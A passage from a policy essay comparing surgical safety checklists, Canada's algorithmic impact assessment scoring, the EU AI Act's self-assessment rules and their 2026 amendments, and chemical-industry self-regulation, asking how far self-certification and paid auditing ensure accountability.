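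*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. Deaths fell by almost half. Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist, and Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) then made a similar comparison across almost the whole province.

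| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Source of the results | Data collectors trained for the study | Routine health records |
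| Introduction of the list | Local project leader, training, visit from the researchers | Left to each hospital |

The changes in the eight hospitals were statistically significant. In Ontario, the changes in deaths and in overall complications were not.

Haynes and colleagues also tracked whether surgical teams carried out six safety steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. The share who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%, which is a plausible reason for the fall in infections. These figures are direct evidence that the teams changed what they did, and the ALTAI trials lack such evidence.

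At one hospital, though, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% while the share of patients receiving all six steps stayed at 94%. Unless this was luck, something other than those six steps must have changed there. Communication may have improved, because the checklist required teams to introduce themselves and discuss the operation beforehand. Staff may also have worked better because they knew they were being studied, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues showed that having a data collector in the operating room did not account for the improvement, but staff in the other rooms presumably knew about the study too.

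### Why Ontario found so little

Urbach and colleagues named the two main possibilities in the subtitle of a later article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014): "Overpromised or Underdelivered?"

The argument that the checklist was underdelivered in Ontario is that hospitals may have ticked the boxes without using it properly. They reported using it in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. The hospitals produced these figures themselves, typically through a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, where several of Haynes's co-authors worked, doubted the reported compliance in an editorial accompanying the Ontario study. The Hospitalist summarized the editorial in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014).

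Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell sharply for patients whose checklist was complete, but did not fall for the others. Urbach and colleagues think selection explains much of this gap. A team rushing to save a dying patient may well skip the checklist, in which case the incomplete checklist did not cause the death.

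Poor introduction of the checklist does not fully explain the Ontario results either. Ontario did not require formal team training, and other studies that found large benefits had usually combined the checklist with such training. But 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some special programme or teaching when they introduced the checklist.

One argument for "overpromised" is that the hospitals in the earlier study had joined a WHO programme, had managers who supported it, and each had a local investigator in charge. Their results may not carry over to ordinary hospitals. Another is publication bias, because a hospital that improves after adopting a checklist is more likely to publish its results than one that does not. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after the change and three had significantly more, so any of the six could have published a favourable result.

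The patients also differed. About 61% of the Ontario operations did not involve a hospital stay, and patients there were already less than half as likely to die as those in the eight hospitals, so there was less room for improvement. Haynes and colleagues found a smaller fall in deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been due to chance. Yet Urbach and colleagues found no significant reduction in deaths among emergency patients or the elderly either. Routine records may have missed some complications, but they are fairly reliable about deaths.

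The Ontario study covered more than 200,000 operations, and its results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That rules out a benefit as large as the one in the eight hospitals, but not a smaller one. Both studies compared outcomes before and after the checklist was introduced, without random assignment, so neither establishes what caused the difference. The list probably helps when a hospital introduces it with effort and has a lot to improve, and does much less when hospitals use it because a ministry wants a completion rate.

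### From the operating room to AI

A surgical checklist mostly reminds people to do things they already agree they should do. Surgeons don't profit from forgetting an antibiotic, so the surgical evidence is relevant to an AI developer's honest oversights but has very little bearing on concealment.

AI checklists also contain few items as clear as a sponge count. Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a closer comparison, because engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed risks that nobody can list in advance. There is little research on whether those checklists work, perhaps because buildings last so long and no two projects are alike. Outcomes are also hard to measure in AI. A hospital knows within 30 days whether a patient has died, whereas a company that uses a hiring tool may never learn that it rejected a good applicant.

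The social side of the surgical checklist carries over better to AI development. A nurse hears the surgeon's answers and can contradict them, and Madaio and colleagues cite research in which nurses felt more able to raise concerns after hospitals introduced checklists. A development team could copy this by answering its checklist questions in a meeting that includes someone with the authority to delay the release. A product manager who fills in the form alone at the end of a project doesn't get this benefit.

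Ontario made reporting of checklist completion compulsory and published the results, but patients could learn almost nothing from a rate of 98% or more about how carefully a team had used the list. A government that only counted the AI questionnaires it received would likewise learn almost nothing about how carefully people had completed them.

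## Canada's compulsory questionnaire for government algorithms

Canada's federal government also collects questionnaires about its algorithms, but it scores the answers and requires departments to publish them. The rule is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that sets rules for the federal civil service. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had to follow it from 1 April 2020. It binds only government bodies, unlike the EU AI Act, which makes some private companies assess their own products.

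The directive covers systems that make an administrative decision about a client or help an official make one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing an application for a benefit, admitting someone to Canada and launching an investigation into a person's conduct. A program that only sorts applications before an officer reads them can therefore be covered. Programs still in testing are exempt, as are those the government developed or bought before April 2020, according to the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

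A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for each system the rules cover. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, is normally responsible for it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guidance, tells departments to answer the questions at the start of the design phase and again before launch, so that the final answers match the system as built. The department publishes the second version on the government's open data website. It must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

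### How the scoring works

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (measures to reduce the risk). An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 and 34, respectively. The risk questions include whether the department can reverse a decision and whether the system uses personal information. The mitigation questions include whom the team consulted and how a client can challenge a decision.

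Unlike ALTAI, the Canadian questionnaire produces a score. Each answer about risk can add points to a "raw impact score" with a maximum of 169. The last column below gives invented scores for a system that decides which farmers receive drought relief.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Drought relief system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
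| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 26 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 92 |

A department can earn up to 77 points for its mitigation answers. If it earns at least 80% of them, which takes 62 points, it can deduct 15% from its raw impact score. Otherwise, the raw score is its final score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that.

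Suppose the drought relief team scores 61 mitigation points when it first completes the form. Before launch, it starts logging every case in which an official overrules the system, and its new answers earn two more points.

| | First assessment | Second assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 92 | 92 |
| Mitigation score | 61 (79%) | 63 (82%) |
| Final score | 92 (54%) | 78.2 (46%) |
| Impact level | III | II |
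| Who may make the final decision | A human | The system |
| Approval needed for launch | Deputy head of the department | None |
| Staff training | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation |

The duties in the last three rows come from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal paper from November 2026, still describes a final human decision as compulsory at the two highest levels. In the example, a log of overruled decisions has removed the requirement for a final human decision, although the risk score is unchanged.

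The deduction gives departments a reason to add safeguards, but it changes the level only for systems near a boundary. A Level III system, for example, can drop to Level II only if its raw score is below about 59%. Departments get the full deduction at 62 points and none of it below that, so a team with 61 has a reason to interpret a question generously.

The boundary between Levels I and II is more worrying. A system with a raw score of 47 (28%) is at Level II, which requires expert review. The deduction lowers its score to 24%, which is Level I, where no review is required. The department's own answers about its safeguards can therefore exempt the system from the review that would have checked those answers.

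The guidance also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is sensible for questions about mitigation, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on questions about risk, a team that never investigated a possible harm scores better than a team that investigated and found one.

One Level I system identifies employment insurance claims that recalculating would not change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists its raw score as 30 and its mitigation score as 29, which is too low for the deduction. At Level I, the department does not need a peer review or have to notify clients about the system. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about their file, but a client who has never heard of the system may have no reason to ask.

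### Peer review and penalties

From Level II upwards, the department must consult at least one expert before launch and publish the review or a plain-language summary. At Level IV it must consult at least two. Experts can be academics, NGO researchers, government specialists or contracted companies. The department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

This is a limited outside check. The department chooses the reviewer and, when it hires a company, also pays for the review, which is the "auditee pays" arrangement again. A federal scientist does not depend on a fee but works for the same government.

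The quality of the reviews has concerned the government too. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review under "Challenges & Risks". In January 2025, nearly five years after departments had to start complying with the directive, the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* set out a standard process to improve the "consistency and robustness" of reviews. Under this process, reviewers examine the completed questionnaire, its supporting documents and the system's technical soundness.

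Under the 2023 version of the directive, a department that ignores it can face any measure that the Financial Administration Act permits and the Treasury Board considers appropriate, but there is no fixed fine. The Secretariat, the Treasury Board's administrative arm, oversees compliance and tells departments in its guidance to be ready to supply evidence for their answers on request. Because the penalty is so vague, deterrence depends mostly on the chance of discovery, which publication increases.

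### The visa assessment and its readers

Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. The system also finds some applicants eligible automatically, but it cannot refuse anyone. Officers make the final decision on every application, which is more human involvement than the system's Level II score requires. The department released its assessment in January 2022, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*.

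Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the assessment and its peer review with what visa applicants wrote on Reddit. The department had rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it automates only favourable findings. The assessment gave little detail about which information the system uses or how the sorting affects an application afterwards. It mentioned bias tests, audit trails and logs, but many of these records are not public. Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long answer.

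The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the system, called the approach "excellent, simple and clear", and recommended experiments with more complex models. The department kept its decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple rules, because they were easier to explain. This exchange was more substantive than ticking a box, but the review dealt mainly with the statistical model and contained little about how officers make decisions.

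The applicants on Reddit rarely mentioned algorithms. They wanted to know why the department had refused them or how long they would have to wait. One had applied for visas so that her parents could be there when her child was born. Das and colleagues argue that the assessment does not adequately capture the harm of waiting. Their evidence is limited, because only about 5% of roughly 3,200 posts were in the groups they tied to these visas, and people who have been refused or have waited a long time have more reason to post. The applicants also could not tell whether the algorithm had made their wait longer.

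Still, this kind of criticism is the best argument for publication. Outsiders could read the department's rating and its reasons, and then dispute them. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) also criticized the published assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. It objected to subjective yes-or-no questions, such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", which left no room to elaborate, and it found little in the assessment about why the tool might go wrong. Two years later, the government added more detailed questions and more space for explanations. The paper may not have influenced that change, but nobody could have made the same objection to ALTAI answers that a company had kept private.

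The other common defence is that departments learn from the exercise. The government's guide says a peer review can help them "have confidence in the quality" of a system and comply with the directive. This is what the office that runs the scheme hopes will happen, which is much weaker evidence than the surgical studies provided. The visa review suggests a department can at least get useful technical advice.

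### The missing assessments

Outsiders can object only to assessments that departments publish. The portal includes assessments of facial recognition for passports and an AI assistant for a backlog of pay cases, but many government systems have none. In November 2025 the government published its first AI register. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, in *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), presented it as a guide to where and how the government uses AI. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in the register and noted that few had completed assessments. They also cite a count by Western University's Starling Centre, which found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about twelve.

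The compliance rate is presumably well above the 4% these figures might suggest. Many tools in the register translate text or search documents and make no decisions about clients. Only 39% of the registered systems, about 160, were in production, while 44% were still in development. Although 86% of the systems are for government employees, this does not exempt them, because the directive covers tools that help an officer judge an application. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual rate without a list of the systems the directive covers.

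Before the register came out, Treasury Board official Kara Beckles said there was no "full and complete list" of how departments were using AI, Global News reported. The Secretariat could hardly pursue a missing assessment for a system it did not know about. The register should help, but officials assembled it from existing records, including published assessments and answers to questions in Parliament, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A system that appeared in none of those records could be missing from the register. Only 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in it.

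The register has no entry named Chinook. The immigration department has used this tool since 2018 to condense visa files so that officers can decide faster. Immigration lawyers complained that refusals had become generic and that officers sometimes relied on the summaries instead of the full applications. The department replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. Chinook may also fall outside the directive because of its age. Each department judges for itself whether the directive applies to a tool, and if it decides that the directive doesn't apply, outsiders have no score or published form to dispute.

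Staff working on the third review also listed the timing of publication among the directive's problems, and a Government of Canada consultation paper from the same review found "critical gaps" in the directive. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) then required departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review findings before launch. An assessment published after launch can still inform the public, but by then the system may have been used to decide thousands of cases.

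### Changes since 2024

The first goal of the next review, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), was to "increase and verify" compliance. Officials proposed that the assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and, before launch, send the Secretariat a signed report confirming that the system met the directive. The Secretariat would publish a yearly summary of these reports. Other proposals would make departments record complaints and cases in which staff overruled a system, and would end the exemption for bodies such as the Auditor General's office. One proposal would instead relax the directive by dropping the duty to release source code.

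The amended directive took effect on 24 June 2025. The government says the amendments strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The current guidance, revised in May 2026, requires departments to approve their assessments and refers to two reporting duties. The 2023 directive had only one, so the signed report was probably kept in some form. A signature makes a named official answerable for a false statement, which may encourage more careful answers. But the report is still the department's account of its own system, and to verify these reports the Secretariat would have to test some of them against evidence.

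The government reviews the directive every two years, so another revision is likely around 2027. It is also preparing a new version of the register. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* records a public consultation from January to March 2026, with a report due that autumn. If the new register linked each system to its assessment, or gave the department's reason for not having one, anyone could count the missing assessments and challenge the reasons.

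## The EU AI Act and assessment by the provider itself

Most governments responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations, but the EU chose binding rules, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages.

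The Act's detailed duties apply to two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI that is a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU product law already requires an outside assessment. The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics (identifying or categorising people by their bodies), critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), policing, migration, and courts and elections. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models.

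Several questions from the 2019 guidelines became legal requirements for these systems. ALTAI's questions about representative data became a requirement that data be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The Act also requires human oversight, accuracy and record-keeping. But in seven of the eight areas on the list, it leaves the assessment before sale to the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name.

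### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The provider also decides whether most of these duties apply to it. The small firm in the earlier example has a tool that reads job applications and picks a shortlist. The full list in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications", so it covers the firm's tool.

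Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below are illustrations, not official rulings.

| Condition in Article 6(3), shortened | A possible example in hiring |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task. | Converting CVs into a common format |
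| It improves the result of work a human has already finished. | Correcting the grammar in a recruiter's interview report |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a human properly reviews the result. | Showing that this year's rejections differ from last year's |
| It prepares material for an assessment. | Translating applications before a recruiter reads them |

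A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means evaluating someone by automated processing of their personal data, for example to predict how well they will perform at work. A tool that ranks applicants by their predicted performance does this, so the firm cannot honestly call it mere preparation for the recruiter's decision. A tool that moves applicants with a required driving licence to the top of the list is harder to classify, because it checks a simple fact but the recruiter may never get to the applicants at the bottom.

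A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to a national authority on request. It does not need anyone's approval. Canadian departments can also avoid review through their own answers, but the consequences are larger in the EU because an exempt system does not need any conformity assessment.

In September 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, more than a hundred civil society organisations asked them to drop this exemption, arguing that it let companies with an interest in avoiding the duties decide whether they had any. The exemption is sensible for simple tools, since a program that only reformats CVs hardly needs a full safety file. The rule on profiling also prevents many of the worst abuses of the exemption. Borderline cases, however, depend on how honestly providers describe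 their own products. To reduce disputes, the Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with a comprehensive list of examples by 2 February 2026.

### Internal control or a notified body

Article 43 determines who assesses a high-risk system. For the seven areas other than biometrics, which include hiring and credit scoring, the provider must use internal control. For biometric systems, the procedure depends on harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A provider that has applied these standards in full may choose between internal control and a notified body. A provider that has applied only some of them, or has none to apply, must normally use a notified body. The Commission can issue "common specifications" to substitute for missing standards.

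The two procedures differ in almost everything except the requirements they test.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system (the firm's procedures for design, testing and monitoring) | The provider verifies its own | The notified body assesses it, then keeps it under surveillance |
| Technical documentation | The provider examines its own file | The notified body examines it and can demand more evidence or tests |
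| Training and test data | No outsider sees them | The notified body gets full access where its task requires it |
| Result | The provider's signed declaration | A certificate, valid for up to four years for listed systems, and the provider's signed declaration |

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and verifies that development and later monitoring match that documentation. The annex does not require the people who make these checks to be different from those who built the system, so internal control can be less independent than even an internal audit.

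Assessment by a notified body is an outside check, but the provider usually chooses and pays the body. To limit shopping around, the Act requires a provider to declare that it has not applied to another notified body at the same time, and requires the bodies to tell each other about approvals they have refused or withdrawn. A notified body can still fail badly, as one did over breast implants. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority acts as the notified body.

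An amendment in 2026 created another exception. The Commission's AI Office now supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms. Where such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body and the provider pays. This removes part of the "auditee pays" problem because the provider doesn't choose its auditor. The arrangement will cover few systems, because few need an outside assessment.

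For AI in products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the law for that product. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, which gives the old and new wording together, shows that the 2026 amendments changed this part of the article but not the rules for the eight listed areas. The new wording confirms that adding AI to a product does not in itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body. If product law lets a manufacturer avoid hiring one by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer still can, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

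### The hiring firm signs its declaration

Suppose the hiring firm accepts that its tool is high-risk because it ranks people. The firm must then set up a quality management system and a risk management process. It has to identify the foreseeable risks to applicants' rights, reduce them, and make sure the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", a judgment the firm itself makes under internal control.

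The firm must also test the tool against measures and thresholds set in advance. This is stricter than ALTAI, but the firm still chooses both the measures and the thresholds. If it used its earlier definition of fairness, the tool would pass even though it shortlisted 20% of men and only 12% of women.

Other provisions make this harder to ignore. The firm must examine its data for bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Its technical documentation must cover potentially discriminatory impacts and the tool's accuracy for specific groups, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. A file that left out the gap between 20% and 12% would be hard to defend to an inspector. The Act also lets the firm, under strict conditions, process sensitive data to detect bias. This could include disability records, but the firm lacked these and would first have to obtain them.

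After checking its own file, the firm signs an EU declaration of conformity. In it, the firm states that the tool complies with the Act and that it issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility". The declaration includes the name and function of the person who signed it. The firm must keep the declaration for ten years and give authorities a copy on request.

The firm then adds the CE marking, the symbol also found on toys and electrical goods, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. An employer who knew to look for this number when buying hiring software could therefore tell from its absence that no notified body had assessed the tool. If the firm later makes a substantial change that it had not planned for in the original assessment, it has to repeat the procedure.

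### Missing standards

Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard also explains what phrases such as "sufficiently representative" mean in practice.

In November 2025, there were no harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) listed their absence among the problems that could jeopardise the Act. In July 2026, legislators were still citing late standards as a reason for delay.

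The hiring firm assesses itself whether or not a standard exists. Without one, it must devise its own solutions, describe them in its file and decide whether they are good enough. ALTAI had the same defect, but each of the firm's answers now concerns a legal duty.

A notified body must assess biometric systems while the standards are missing. Once the standards arrive, providers that apply them in full can switch to internal control. The standards would therefore give hiring firms a stricter test to apply to themselves, but let biometrics firms go without outside assessment.

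The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this reliance on standards soon after the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. They pointed out that the European standards organisations are private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights, yet would do much of the Act's real rule-making. How large a gap between men and women is acceptable is partly a political question, so a technical committee is an odd body to decide it, but without a standard each provider decides alone.

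### The case for internal control

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission justified internal control mainly by arguing that the field of AI was new and innovative and that auditing expertise was only beginning to build up. Existing notified bodies knew about the safety of products such as machines and medical equipment, but had much less experience with discrimination in hiring. The Commission thought that checks by the provider, combined with strong enforcement after sale, were a reasonable solution for an early phase.

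Cost and speed also favoured internal control. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average high-risk system worth 170,000 euros, and that verification would cost another 3,000 to 7,500 euros. A provider can start its own assessment at any time. If every maker of hiring, credit and exam software had needed a certificate, they would have had to wait for the same few auditors.

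Later events partly support this argument. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission reported delays in designating conformity assessment bodies, even though few are needed under the Act. But part of the shortage may result from the choice to rely on internal control. Testing companies have little reason to train specialists in hiring software if its providers don't have to get an outside assessment.

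Smuha and other legal scholars responded to the 2021 proposal by calling for more independent control before systems go on sale. They worried that providers would interpret and apply rules about other people's rights with too little supervision. This objection is stronger for hiring software than for many ordinary products, because a buyer may notice that a kettle is faulty, but a rejected applicant rarely learns how the software treated everyone else.

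The Act lets the Commission require assessment by notified bodies in the other seven areas without a full new law, although Parliament or the national governments can object. The Commission must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether there are enough qualified bodies.

### How a wrong answer could come to light

The Commission's argument also relies on enforcement after sale. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale. They can demand a provider's technical documentation and, where necessary, access to its data. They can also re-examine a system that its provider has declared not to be high-risk, and fine the provider if they find that it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

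For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two applies. If the hiring firm had a turnover of 2 million euros, its maximum fine would be 60,000 euros. By the Commission's 2021 estimates, complying would cost it between 9,000 and 14,500 euros. Counting only the fine, evasion would be cheaper on average unless the chance of being caught and fined the maximum was above 15% at the low cost estimate, or 24% at the high one.

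In practice, the firm would have more to lose. An authority can order it to withdraw the tool, clients may leave, and rejected applicants can sue under discrimination law. The firm can also be fined separately for giving an authority false information. But how much these risks deter the firm depends largely on how likely it is to be caught.

An authority needs some reason to examine a particular file. Job applicants can complain to the authority, and employers that use a high-risk system to help choose staff must tell applicants they are using it. But if the provider has wrongly declared its tool not to be high-risk, the employer has no such duty, and applicants may never suspect that software was involved. For those systems, the EU database may be the only place an outsider can find out that the provider claimed an exemption.

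### The changes of 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending the duty to register exempt systems in that database, as part of a package to simplify the Act. It argued that registration was a disproportionate burden because these systems posed no significant risk, and that providers would still have to document their reasoning. That argument depends on providers having classified their systems correctly, which the register helps outsiders to question. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change in a joint opinion in January 2026, warning that it would weaken accountability and tempt providers to misuse the exemption.

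The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees followed five days later, according to a briefing by EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the duty to register, which it calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for claiming the exemption or list the countries where they offer the system, but they must still name the condition they rely on. A journalist could therefore find out that a company considers its hiring tool merely preparatory, but would have to ask the company for its reasons.

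The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties for the eight listed areas were due to begin.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU product law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

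Legislators attributed the delay to the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. It would have been awkward to make thousands of firms certify themselves against requirements that nobody had yet translated into technical terms. Applicants and borrowers now have to wait another 16 months for the protection.

Several changes made the rules lighter for smaller companies. All small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies can now use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had reserved for the smallest firms. The rule that caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower, now also covers larger companies with up to about 750 employees. For such a company with a turnover of 100 million euros, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties fell from 15 million euros to 3 million.

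The AI Office, by contrast, gained stronger powers over the systems it supervises. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to give access to its AI systems. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. The regulation also allows the office to appoint independent outside auditors. These powers could lead providers to assess themselves more honestly, if the office has enough staff to use them. The Commission estimated in its 2025 proposal that the office would need 53 full-time posts for its new tasks and could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff.

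No provider has had to comply with the high-risk rules yet, so there are no data on their outcomes. Nobody knows how many providers will claim the exemption, how many declarations will be wrong, or how often authorities will check. The data will still be incomplete after December 2027, because the duties do not apply to a system already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore still be using a hiring tool in 2030 that has never gone through even internal control.

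## Self-certification and paid auditors in other industries

The EU will have no results from its rules for high-risk AI for years, so in the argument about AI audits, both critics and defenders of self-assessment point to its record in older industries. Defenders can cite aviation, where manufacturers' own engineers approved much of the design work during decades when flying became steadily safer. Much of this evidence is anecdotal, but researchers have followed thousands of American chemical plants and run a randomised experiment on auditors' pay in India.

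### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole American chemical industry. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one firm hurt the reputation of even the careful ones. At the end of the decade the industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

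Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as emergency planning and pollution. The pollution code required firms to keep reducing their waste, but let each firm decide by how much. Every year each firm assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

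In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox asked whether members of the programme had cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They could check because American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government since 1987. They followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, until 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit that year.

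Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members sped up while members continued at about their old pace.

King and Lenox suspected that membership in Responsible Care could act as a "smoke screen", because a firm with a poor record could join and look like everyone else. But members may instead have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully. The programme may also have helped indirectly by turning critics' attention to the firms outside it. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own past, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though few firms joined or left after 1990, which limited that test. The evidence that Responsible Care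 made its members worse is therefore weak, but King and Lenox found no sign that it made them improve faster than outsiders.

They contrasted it with the American nuclear industry, which also has its own body to inspect plants. That body has twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators were also checking one another, but a public authority could act on their findings.

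### Adding an outside certificate

Other economists later extended the data to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by about 16%. Using similar methods, they found that membership reduced accidents by 0.7 to 3 a year per 100 plants, depending on the method.

The contrast probably arises because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) similarly suggest in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that safety rules may be in every plant's own interest. A voluntary code is more likely to work when the firm itself would suffer from breaking it.

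In 1996 the association tried to make the programme more credible by introducing reviews by other companies in the industry, but these were not audits and did not look for breaches of the law. Li and colleagues describe a test in which a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. About 19 plants answered all nine. When the group repeated the test in 1998, after the reviews had begun, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the required information.

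The industry gave a new answer to King and Lenox in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 members also had to have the management system itself certified by an accredited outside auditing firm, and to renew the certificate every three years. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme.

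Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found that third-party certification, which looked like the remedy critics of self-assessment usually ask for, had no discernible effect on emissions. Their paper, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants either.

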